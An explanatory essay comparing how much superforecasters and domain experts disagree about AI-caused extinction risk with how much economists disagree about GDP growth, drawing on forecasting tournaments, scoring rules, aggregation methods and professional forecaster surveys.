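# How much skilled forecasters disagree about existential risk, compared with economic and technological forecasts

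## Who counts as a skilled forecaster, and what are they asked to forecast?

Existential risk is the chance of an event that kills everyone or causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. There are no past cases to count, so researchers have to rely on people's judgement to estimate it. They have mainly asked two groups, superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within about a year. Researchers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a question's subject, such as AI, biology or nuclear weapons, whether or not they have ever made a forecast. Both groups also forecast economic growth and technological progress, so researchers can compare how much they disagree about extinction and about these topics.

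On growth the two groups barely differ. When Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked how fast the US economy would grow in the years leading up to 2030 and to 2050, the median economist and the median superforecaster both answered 2.5% a year, for both periods. Extinction is another matter. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of June to October 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median AI expert's estimate was about eight times as high. (The institute, FRI for short, ran the XPT and most of the studies that followed it.)

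The contrast is rough, because economists are not AI experts and the two surveys were more than three years apart. Interpreting it requires knowing who these forecasters are and what they have been tested on.

### Where superforecasters come from

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) defines a forecasting tournament, roughly, as a competition on equal terms that reveals who gives the more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes a long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, even in their own fields. The tournaments that produced the superforecasters started from that finding. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, wanted better forecasts, so from 2011 to 2015 it paid five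 research teams to compete at forecasting world events.

The Good Judgment Project won the forecasting tournament by a wide margin each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, on subjects including pandemics, changes of leader, international negotiations and economic shifts. One typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests, so they were not representative of the public. Nearly two thirds of those admitted had some postgraduate training.

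After the first year, the project picked out its 60 best performers, about the top 2%, and put them into five teams of twelve. If they had done well only by luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found no sign of this, so luck alone can't explain their results. But the chosen forecasters also gained better teammates, so their second-year lead reflects both their talent and their new teams.

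Most of the superforecasters in later studies come from these tournaments. The company Good Judgment Inc. adds others who have been highly accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. To learn what sets good forecasters apart, the project's researchers measured intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, working conditions and effort. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that a model combining such variables correlates at 0.64 with accuracy, which leaves more than half of the variation between forecasters unexplained. The strongest single behavioural predictor was how often a person updated a forecast.

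The limits of the record matter as much as its quality. In the first two years, questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. An extinction question asked in 2022 about the year 2100 stays open about 280 times as long as the average question did. The tournaments included questions about pandemics and conflict. IARPA could also have asked whether a tenth of humanity would die within a year and scored the forecasts, but the answer would almost certainly have been no, and forecasters who said 1 in 1,000 would have scored nearly the same as those who said 1 in 100,000.

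### Scoring a forecast, and the trouble with rare events

IARPA scored the forecasters with the Brier score, which measures how far a forecast was from what happened. The score is the sum, across all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2.

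If someone gives an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening, their score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. If they say 90% on ten questions and nine of the events happen, their average score is 0.18. Someone who said 99% on all ten would average 0.196, because the larger penalty for the one miss outweighs the smaller penalties for the nine hits. Someone who said 50% every time would average 0.5. Statisticians call this scoring rule proper because it rewards people for reporting what they really believe.

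By this measure the superforecasters' lead was large. Mellers and colleagues report that in the second year, superforecasters averaged 0.25 on forecasts made in the first week of a question, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training in probability and 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week the three averages were 0.07, 0.16 and 0.26. Everyone does better as the deadline nears and news comes in, so the first-week numbers are more relevant to long-range forecasting, though even those concern events only a few months away.

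None of this is much help in judging a forecast of 1 in 1,000. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and another gives each 1 in 10,000. The chance that none of them happens is 74% if the first forecaster is right and 97% if the second is. That is by far the most likely result, and it would barely favour one forecaster over the other, although their estimates differ tenfold. Their Brier scores on each non-event would differ by about two millionths. Rejecting the first forecaster's estimates at the usual 5% level would take about 3,000 such questions without a single event. The Good Judgment Project's first two years had 199 questions in all, which were not selected for rarity.

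A larger difference between forecasters is easier to detect. If one of them had given each event a 1 in 100 chance, 300 non-events would count against that estimate, since it implies only a 5% chance that none of the events would happen. But this test needs hundreds of separate rare events, all of them scored, and human extinction by 2100 is a single event. Changing the scoring rule does not help much either. Logarithmic scoring penalizes extreme errors more heavily than the Brier score does, but the heavier penalty applies only when a rare event occurs.

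Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest tenth made their scores worse, as it should if their 63% means something different from 60%. Mellers and colleagues conclude in their 2019 chapter that superforecasters can reliably use at least 12 levels of probability, compared with the seven on the scale that US intelligence analysts use. But twelve equal steps are each more than eight percentage points wide, so estimates of 0.38% and 3% both fall into the lowest step, and the test doesn't show whether a superforecaster can distinguish them. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the true risk could lie above or below the numbers his own tournament had produced.

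### Experts, and how far superforecasters beat them

These studies select superforecasters for their past forecasting accuracy and experts for their professional credentials. For the XPT, two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Karger and colleagues found their economists through publication databases, conference programmes and the staff lists of leading economics departments. Some of these experts may be excellent forecasters, but neither selection process tested their accuracy.

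Many readers of the tournament results concluded that it hardly matters, since superforecasters beat experts anyway. In the best-known version of this claim, superforecasters outperformed intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read classified material. David Ignatius reported a similar figure in the *Washington Post* in November 2013. Later writers supported it with a study by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues. On 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts.

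Goldstein's team combined the two groups' forecasts differently, so a difference in accuracy could come from the people or from the algorithm applied to the volunteers' forecasts. The analysts traded contracts on events in an internal prediction market, and the price served as the group's probability. There was apparently little trading, and markets with little trading make poor forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers stated their probabilities directly. An algorithm then combined the latest ones, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more promising test results. It also pushed the combined figure towards 0 or 1, because each person holds only part of the available information and a plain average therefore tends to be too close to 50%.

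*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the research consultancy Arb (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), points out that the Good Judgment Project also ran its own prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. The plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning algorithm after seeing the results, though they replied that several others came within 2% of it. The reviewers could find only one study that fairly compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters' advantage was about 3%.

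Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment Inc., conceded that the winning pool had mixed ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, and that no direct comparison between superforecasters and the analysts exists. They added that in the following year the project ran a market for superforecasters only, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the winning algorithm. Superforecasters would therefore probably have beaten the analysts' market, but this inference relies on results from different questions and compares the top 2% of one population with an unselected group from another. Nobody has rerun the contest with only the top 2% of the analysts.

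It is also doubtful whether the analysts count as domain experts. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review by technicalities and colleagues, noted that the questions ranged widely while analysts specialise, so an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble. His objection weakens the study equally as evidence for and against the claim that superforecasters beat experts. Tetlock's 2005 book on expert political judgement is no better as evidence. Its "dilettantes" were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, although the book is reputed to show that well-read generalists match specialists.

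Skilled forecasters have a solid lead over ordinary forecasters, but their lead over experts is small or unmeasured when the experts' opinions are combined with the same algorithm. On AI, experts might even do better. The Arb reviewers gave a 40% probability that expertise helps significantly in a field as technical as machine learning.

### Three kinds of forecast

Economic quantities, such as annual GDP growth, are the most familiar kind. They are numbers on a continuous scale, so a respondent can give a best guess along with a low and a high figure. Statistical agencies publish the outcomes on a regular schedule. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s, so decades of predictions can be checked against results. A forecast of growth in the late 2040s can't be checked until then, but the forecaster can learn from nearly a hundred quarterly figures in the meantime.

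Forecasts of technological milestones are either dates or probabilities that something will exist by a given date. In the growth study, for example, Karger and colleagues asked how likely AI was to make slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. The rapid scenario included systems that outperform every freelance software engineer. Such questions give forecasters feedback when the date is near, but less consistently than economic questions do, because a milestone arrives only once and people can disagree about whether it has arrived. In this study, the forecasters had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match.

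Forecasters asked about catastrophic and existential events have to estimate the probability of something that has not happened in modern times, if ever. The XPT had questions about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning an event that kills more than 10% of humans within a short period (five years, in Karger's account). Survivors of a catastrophe could score the forecasts, but nobody could after an extinction, so the only feedback anyone will ever receive on extinction forecasts is that it has not happened yet.

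That feedback is very weak. If a 0.38% risk is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first ten years is 99.95%. For a risk eight times as large, it is 99.6%. Both sides therefore expect a quiet decade, and people who think the danger will come with more powerful AI expect even less risk in the early years than an even spread implies. To get around this problem, FRI added dozens of shorter-run questions to the XPT, so that it can compare the same people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. This will measure how accurate the forecasters are on those questions, but it won't score their extinction estimates.

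## How can disagreement about rare catastrophes be measured against disagreement about GDP?

Whether forecasters disagree more about extinction than about economic growth depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 0.0001% and another at 0.1%, while two economists expect growth of 2.0% and 2.9% a year. In percentage points, the economists are about nine times as far apart as the other two. As a ratio, the higher extinction estimate is a thousand times the lower, while the higher growth forecast is only 1.45 times the lower. Anyone who calls one disagreement larger therefore has to say which measure they are using.

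### Differences, ratios and odds

The simplest measure is the difference between two forecasts. On AI extinction by 2100, the XPT's AI experts (about 3%) and superforecasters (0.38%) were 2.6 percentage points apart. The difference is the right number for calculating expected losses, because cutting a risk from 3% to 2% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 2% to 1%. But it can't be compared directly with a difference in GDP forecasts, because a percentage point of probability and a percentage point of growth are different units. An economy that grows by 2.9% a year instead of 2.0% is 25% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. Adding 0.9 points to the chance of extinction raises expected deaths by 72 million in a population of 8 billion.

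The two estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, 3% and 0.38%, differ by a factor of 7.9. Ratios make differences between small probabilities easier to see than subtraction does, but they depend on how the question is worded. If the same people had estimated the chance that humanity avoids extinction by AI, their answers would have been 97% and 99.62%, a ratio of 1.03.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio of two estimates p and q is

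[p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)].

The odds ratio between forecasts of 3% and 0.38% is 8.1. It stays the same if the question is about survival, except that the other group now has the higher odds. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio of the probabilities for rare events, but not for common ones. For example, 90% is only 1.8 times 50%, but its odds are nine times as high.

Odds ratios also show how much evidence separates two people. By Bayes's rule, a piece of evidence multiplies someone's odds by how many times likelier that evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely if AI will cause human extinction as if it will not. Such evidence doubles the odds three times, and each doubling is one bit. Moving from 0.0001% to 0.1% takes about ten bits.

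| Measure | Formula | Extinction: 3% and 0.38% | Extinction: 0.1% and 0.0001% | Growth: 2.9% and 2.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | p − q | 2.6 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Ratio | p/q | 7.9 | 1,000 | 1.45 |
| Odds ratio | [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)] | 8.1 | about 1,000 | none, as growth is not a probability |
| Gap in base-10 logarithms | log p − log q | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.16 |

These measures compare two estimates at a time. To measure disagreement across a whole group, an analyst can take the base-10 logarithm of every estimate (1% becomes −2 and 0.1% becomes −3) and calculate the standard deviation. A standard deviation of 1 means estimates typically lie a factor of ten from the group's centre. In a group split evenly between 0.38% and 3%, the standard deviation is 0.45, a factor of 2.8. Five people who answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20% have a standard deviation of 1.8,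 a factor of about 65. For five economists who forecast growth of 1.5%, 1.8%, 2.0%, 2.3% and 2.9%, the standard deviation is 0.1, a factor of about 1.25.

Zero has no logarithm, so if the lowest of the five forecasters had answered 0% instead of 0.0001%, the analyst would have to drop that answer or replace it with a made-up small number. Either choice could change the standard deviation a lot. The interquartile range is safer because it stays the same whatever the lowest forecaster answers below 0.1%. It runs from 0.1% to 3% for the catastrophe forecasts, a factor of 30, and from 1.8% to 2.3% for the growth forecasts, a factor of 1.3.

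Growth forecasts can be zero or negative, so ratios and logarithms only work for them when everyone expects the economy to grow. Asking whether growth will exceed a given threshold avoids this problem. Suppose two economists expect growth of 2% and 3%, and each has a bell-shaped forecast with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. They give chances of 24% and 50% that growth will exceed 3%, an odds ratio of 3.2. For growth above 8%, the same forecasts give chances of about 1 in 110,000 and 1 in 5,600, an odds ratio of nearly 20. The ratio is larger because the event is rarer, and a small difference between two forecasts becomes a large ratio in the tails, though the effect would be smaller with fatter tails than a bell curve. Rarity alone may therefore explain some of the enormous ratios in extinction forecasts. A strict comparison would set them beside economists' probabilities for equally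 rare booms and slumps.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement?

Another way to put extinction and growth on a common scale is to ask what share of the total uncertainty comes from people disagreeing with each other. Imagine picking a forecaster i at random and then drawing an outcome Y from that person's forecast. The variance of Y splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var_i(Y)] + Var(E_i[Y]).

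The total variance in a group's forecasts has two parts. Within-forecaster uncertainty is the average of the variances that individual forecasters give, and between-forecaster disagreement is the variance of their central estimates. Dividing the disagreement by the total gives a share without units, which an analyst can calculate for any kind of question.

Suppose half of a group of economists expect GDP growth of 2% and half expect 3%, and each economist's forecast has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The variance within each forecast is 1.4² = 1.96, and the variance between the economists' expected values is 0.5² = 0.25. Disagreement therefore makes up about 11% of the total variance.

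For a yes-or-no event, Y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives the event probability p, the variance of Y under that forecast is p(1 − p), so the within part is the mean of p(1 − p) and the between part is the variance of p. If half of a group puts extinction at 0.1% and half at 20%, the within part is 0.0805 and the between part is 0.0099. Disagreement again makes up 11% of the total variance.

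By this measure, two camps that put extinction at 0.1% and 20%, a 250-fold difference in odds, disagree no more than economists whose GDP forecasts are one percentage point apart. This is because even people who put extinction at 20% do not know whether it will happen, and their uncertainty about the outcome outweighs the distance between the camps. The size of the lower estimate hardly matters, since cutting it from 0.1% to 0.0001% would raise disagreement's share of the total uncertainty only from 11.0% to 11.1%. With one camp near zero, the other would have to be at about 67% for that share to reach half. For two camps of equal size at the XPT medians of 0.38% and 3%, the share is 1%. The share is almost inevitably low when all the estimates are small, so a low share is not a sign of consensus.

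The within part also means something different for the two kinds of question. An economist who is less sure about growth gives a wider range, which raises the within part. But a forecaster who wavers between 1% and 10% for extinction before settling on 3% adds as much to the within part as one who never doubted the 3%.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows that a split like the one for variance exists for every proper scoring rule. In each case, the uncertainty of the averaged forecast equals the forecasters' average uncertainty plus their average distance from the averaged forecast. Squared error gives the version for GDP growth, which economists have long applied to surveys of forecasters, and the Brier score gives the version for yes-or-no events.

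Krüger also proves that, for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, the disagreement term equals the improvement in score that a group gets by averaging its forecasts. The camps at 0.1% and 20% have an average forecast of 10.05%. If extinction doesn't happen, the squared error of that forecast is 0.0101, while the camps' own squared errors average 0.0200. If extinction does happen, the figures are 0.8091 and 0.8190. Averaging reduces the error by 0.0099 in both cases, which is the between part calculated above.

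With logarithmic scoring, the disagreement between two equal camps becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) gives the formula as

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two forecasts and M is their average. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra logarithmic penalty that someone should expect from forecasting M when P (or Q) is right. In base-2 logarithms the result lies between 0 and 1 bit. For the camps at 0.1% and 20% it is 0.10 bits out of a total uncertainty of 0.47, so disagreement makes up 22% of the total instead of 11%. For 0.38% and 3% it is 0.008 bits, or 7% instead of 1%.

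This divergence also measures how much someone who thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right can expect to learn from the outcome about which one is right. One full bit would settle the question. A single growth figure would provide about 0.09 bits about the two groups of economists, ten times as much as finding out whether extinction occurs would provide about the camps at 0.38% and 3%.

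### Which average?

Comparing groups means reducing each group's forecasts to one number, and for extinction the choice of average can matter more than the choice of group. The arithmetic mean of the five estimates above (0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 20%) is 4.7%, and the median is 0.4%. The geometric mean of odds, found by multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability, is about 0.2%. The highest of these averages is some 24 times the lowest, which is three times the ratio between the estimates of the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. For the five growth forecasts, the choice of average makes little difference, since the mean is 2.1%, the median 2.0% and the geometric mean 2.05%.

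Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of average to the choice of scoring rule. For each proper scoring rule (with some exceptions when there are more than two outcomes), one way of averaging guarantees the largest improvement over copying a forecaster picked at random, whatever happens. For the Brier score it is the arithmetic mean, and for logarithmic scoring it is the geometric mean of odds. People who use logarithmic scoring treat 0.01 and 0.001 as "quite different", while people who use the Brier score treat them as nearly the same, so choosing a rule is a value judgement. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, three weather models give a hurricane a 10%, 25% and 70% chance of hitting Miami. The two averages are 35% and 31%, so the choice hardly matters. It matters for extinction because the estimates are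 so close to zero.

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose the camps at 0.1% and 20% both learn something that multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The geometric mean of their odds gives 13.7% in either order. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 36% if the camps update first and 53% if an analyst averages first and then updates the average. This argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the two camps probably differ in how strongly they expected the new evidence, and whoever expected it more should then get more weight.

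Krüger finds some support for each side. Under the Brier score and its relatives, the arithmetic mean is the most central forecast, meaning it has the smallest possible average distance from the individual forecasts. Under logarithmic scoring, either average can be the most central, depending on the direction in which one measures the distance. But when the individual forecasters are well calibrated, their arithmetic mean is underconfident, and this underconfidence grows as they disagree more.

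The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean over averaging log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds. Its first argument is that the averaged probabilities of mutually exclusive events should add up correctly. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give a different one 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5% instead of 100%. An analyst could rescale the three figures, but then the estimate for the first event would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two. This matters for existential risk because researchers often ask about AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war separately and then want a total.

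The essay also points out that log odds have no lower limit, so one unreliable person can lower the result without limit. If the lowest of the five estimates fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds would drop from 0.2% to about 0.01%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 4.7%. The arithmetic mean is instead vulnerable to high estimates, and the one person who said 20% accounts for 85% of it. A commenter under the essay gave the example of a lottery ticket that nine people say has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and one says has a 1 in 10 chance. The arithmetic mean is 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain.

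Another commenter replied with a case in which the same numbers should lead to the opposite conclusion. Ten people forecast whether someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says 1 in 10. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies, and the two sides dispute this very point about extinction. Someone who gives a very low figure may have strong evidence of safety, or may have started from a low base rate and seen no reason to change it.

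A third commenter simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at random times. Experts who stopped later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, so averaging log odds worked better than averaging probabilities. Commenters also cited data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where medians and averages of log odds beat averages of probabilities on yes-or-no questions. This evidence is useful, but it covers only ordinary questions.

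An extreme answer at either end has little effect on the median, and the median still works when some answers are zero. But it doesn't show how far away the other answers are. If the two highest of the five estimates rose from 3% and 20% to 30% and 90%, the median would still be 0.4%.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know expected losses, which are proportional to probability. If they consider the five forecasters equally likely to be right, they should use the arithmetic mean of 4.7%, which implies 376 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. The geometric mean of odds would imply 16 million. For this decision, disagreement is best measured in percentage points, and on that scale a sceptic's forecast of 0.1% is almost the same as one of 0.0001%.

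Odds ratios are better for measuring how far apart two people's beliefs are and what it would take to bring them together, because they correspond to amounts of evidence. Plain ratios compare how surprised two people would be by an event. A person's surprise, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability they gave the event. Extinction by AI would surprise someone who had said 3% by 5.1 bits and someone who had said 0.38% by 8.0 bits. Survival would surprise them by only 0.04 and 0.005 bits, respectively.

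Comparing disagreement about extinction with disagreement about growth requires several of these measures. The median is the most practical central estimate, since extreme answers and zeros barely affect it. For extinction, odds ratios between medians show how far apart two groups are, and the interquartile range and standard deviation of the logarithms show the spread within each group. Differences between growth forecasts need to be measured in percentage points, and also as ratios where every forecast is positive. The variance share works for both subjects, but small probabilities keep it low even when people disagree strongly.

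## How much do forecasters disagree about the economy?

Most professional economists' forecasts of US growth over a decade fall within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other. Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia puts the same questions to a panel from banks, consultancies and universities in its Survey of Professional Forecasters. *Forecasters Predict Higher Growth in 2026* (2026), the survey's first-quarter report, gives a median of 2.1% a year across 25 forecasts for 2026 to 2035. The middle half lay between 2.0% and 2.2%, and the highest forecast was only 1.4 times the lowest.

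The panel also forecast productivity, consumer prices and stock returns. All figures in this table are annual averages in per cent.

| Forecast | Answers | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2026–2035 | 25 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.20 | 2.52 | 0.20 |
| Productivity growth, 2026–2035 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.45 | 1.80 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 0.55 |
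| Inflation, 2026–2030 | 27 | 2.02 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 0.27 |
| Inflation, 2031–2035 | 27 | 1.68 | 2.04 | 2.20 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| Stock returns, 2026–2035 | 19 | 4.00 | 5.90 | 7.00 | 8.50 | 13.50 | 2.25 |

The forecasters disagree much more about productivity growth than about economic growth, although economic growth is roughly the sum of productivity growth and growth in hours worked. Those who expect faster productivity growth may also expect slower growth in hours, which would partly offset their differences. They disagree most about stocks. An investment of $100 would grow to $148 in ten years under the lowest forecast and to $355 under the highest.

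The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) gives median unemployment forecasts of 4.2% or 4.3% for every year from 2026 to 2029. Disagreement is clearest in estimates of the natural rate, the unemployment rate of an economy in equilibrium. The forecasters who use this concept put it between 3.7% and 4.5%, with a median of 4.25%.

The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a similar survey for the euro area. ECB (2026) reports that about 65% of respondents in the third-quarter round forecast inflation of exactly 2.0% for 2031. The average growth forecasts were 0.6% for 2026, 1.2% for 2027, 1.3% for 2028 and 1.2% for 2031. The average unemployment forecast fell from 6.3% for 2026 to 6.1% for 2031. About 15% of respondents expected output to fall in at least one of the next four quarters, but none expected it to fall in two consecutive quarters.

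### Does disagreement grow with the horizon?

Forecasters don't disagree more about inflation in later years, even though they know less about them. The US panel's standard deviation was slightly smaller for 2031–2035 than for the five years before. The likely reason is that the Federal Reserve and the ECB both aim for 2% inflation, so a forecaster with no information about a distant year can forecast the target.

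Growth forecasts may even converge over longer horizons. Colliers' *quick hits consensus forecasts sifting through the data*, a property firm's summary of a survey by the company Consensus Economics, gives a range of 1.3% to 2.4% for US growth in 2026. That is a spread of 1.1 points, compared with 0.74 points for the Philadelphia panel's ten-year forecasts. The comparison is loose because the panels differ, but booms and slumps should affect a ten-year average less than a single year's growth.

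Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why Do Forecasters Disagree?*, used Consensus Economics data to follow forecasts of US growth and inflation for a given calendar year, from 24 months before the year ended to one month before. Disagreement was greatest at the longest horizons and shrank as data for the year came in. In their model, each forecaster combines a noisy private reading of the current state of the economy with a prior belief about its long-run average. Forecasters who differed only in their information would nearly agree at long horizons, because the current state of the economy is little help in predicting growth two years later. Since forecasters disagreed most at those horizons, and the differences in their views persisted over time, Patton and Timmermann conclude that they hold different priors or use different models.

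*Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2016) examines longer-range forecasts from the Blue Chip survey of US financial forecasters. As the horizon lengthens, disagreement falls for growth, stays roughly flat for inflation and rises for the Federal Reserve's policy rate, but some remains at every horizon. The paper reproduces this pattern with a model in which forecasters use the same equations but have different information. Forecasters in the model cannot be sure whether a change in the data is a passing shock or a lasting shift in the trend, so those who see different signals, or update at different times, form different views of the trend and carry them into their long-run forecasts.

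The two results on growth are compatible because they cover different horizons. Patton and Timmermann compared forecasts for years with no data yet against forecasts for years that were almost over, so most of the convergence they found comes from published figures. Andrade and colleagues compared only years that lay ahead. The two explanations for long-run disagreement compete, however. Forecasters who disagree because they have different information should converge when they share it, but those with different priors may still disagree after sharing everything they know.

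The euro-area survey contains an example of each. Forecasters cut their average growth forecast for 2026 by 0.4 points in a single quarter, mainly because they had all seen the same weak first-quarter figures. Their average inflation forecast for 2026 stayed at 2.7%, although some forecasters lowered theirs because energy prices had dropped after the conflict in the Middle East eased, and others raised theirs because the conflict had lasted longer than they had expected.

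Growth over a century is much harder to forecast. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, asked a small panel of growth experts for percentiles of average growth in output per person up to 2050 and up to 2100, and compared the answers with a statistical model. Their main estimate for the world from 2010 to 2100 has a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 points. That standard deviation includes each expert's own uncertainty, so it overstates how much the experts disagreed. Still, a modest spread in growth rates compounds over 90 years. At 1.0% a year, one standard deviation below the median, world income per person would be 2.4 times as high in 2100 as in 2010. At 3.2%, one standard deviation above, it would be 17 times as high. The second outcome is about seven times the first, close to the ratio between the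 XPT medians for extinction by AI.

### Growth under three paths for AI

The growth study by Karger and colleagues is the best test of how disagreement changes when conditions become unfamiliar, because the same people forecast the same quantity under several assumptions. It covers 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers mostly combine the AI company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts". The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

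Respondents first forecast the economy as they expected it to develop, then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The scenarios describe only capabilities, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would adopt the technology. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance and superforecasters gave it 12.6%.

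The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth in per cent, with the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Group | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (2.0–3.0) | 3.3 (2.9–4.5) | 2.5 (2.0–3.0) | 3.5 (3.0–4.5) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (2.1–3.2) | 3.7 (3.0–6.0) | 3.0 (2.1–5.5) | 5.3 (3.1–10.0) |
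| Superforecasters | 2.5 (2.3–2.9) | 3.7 (3.0–5.0) | 2.5 (2.2–3.1) | 4.0 (2.6–5.0) |
| General public | 2.4 (2.0–3.0) | 3.5 (3.0–5.0) | 3.0 (2.0–4.0) | 4.5 (3.1–7.0) |

The groups' expectations for the late 2020s are almost identical. Even under rapid AI, their medians differ by only 0.4 points, while the quartiles within each group are 1.6 to 3.0 points apart, so group membership is a weak predictor of someone's forecast. It is a better predictor for the late 2040s. Under rapid AI, the median AI expert expects 1.8 points more growth than the median economist, which is more than the distance between the economists' quartiles.

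The 2.5% median is unusually high, exceeding eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with for 2025–2029. It also almost equals the highest ten-year forecast on the Philadelphia Fed's panel, though for slightly different years. The narrow range on that panel therefore understates how much economists in general disagree. Who took part may also matter, since only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but they couldn't correct for any unusual interest in AI among them.

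In their written explanations, economists most often said that technology spreads slowly. They pointed to electrification, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that if AI advanced rapidly, social unrest or existential risk could hold back growth.

Other researchers expect far smaller or far larger effects from AI. Daron Acemoglu has estimated that it will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Some writers discuss growth of around 30% a year, but no group's median in the survey is close to that, even under the rapid scenario.

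### Disagreement under unfamiliar conditions

Forecasters disagree more about scenarios in which AI progresses faster. For 2025–2029, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles is 0.7 points within each group in the slow scenario, where the world stays much like today's. In the moderate scenario, it is 0.8 points for economists, 0.9 for superforecasters and 1.0 for AI experts. In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms most people, the gap is at least twice as wide as in the slow one, at 1.6 points for economists, 2.0 for superforecasters and 3.0 for AI experts.

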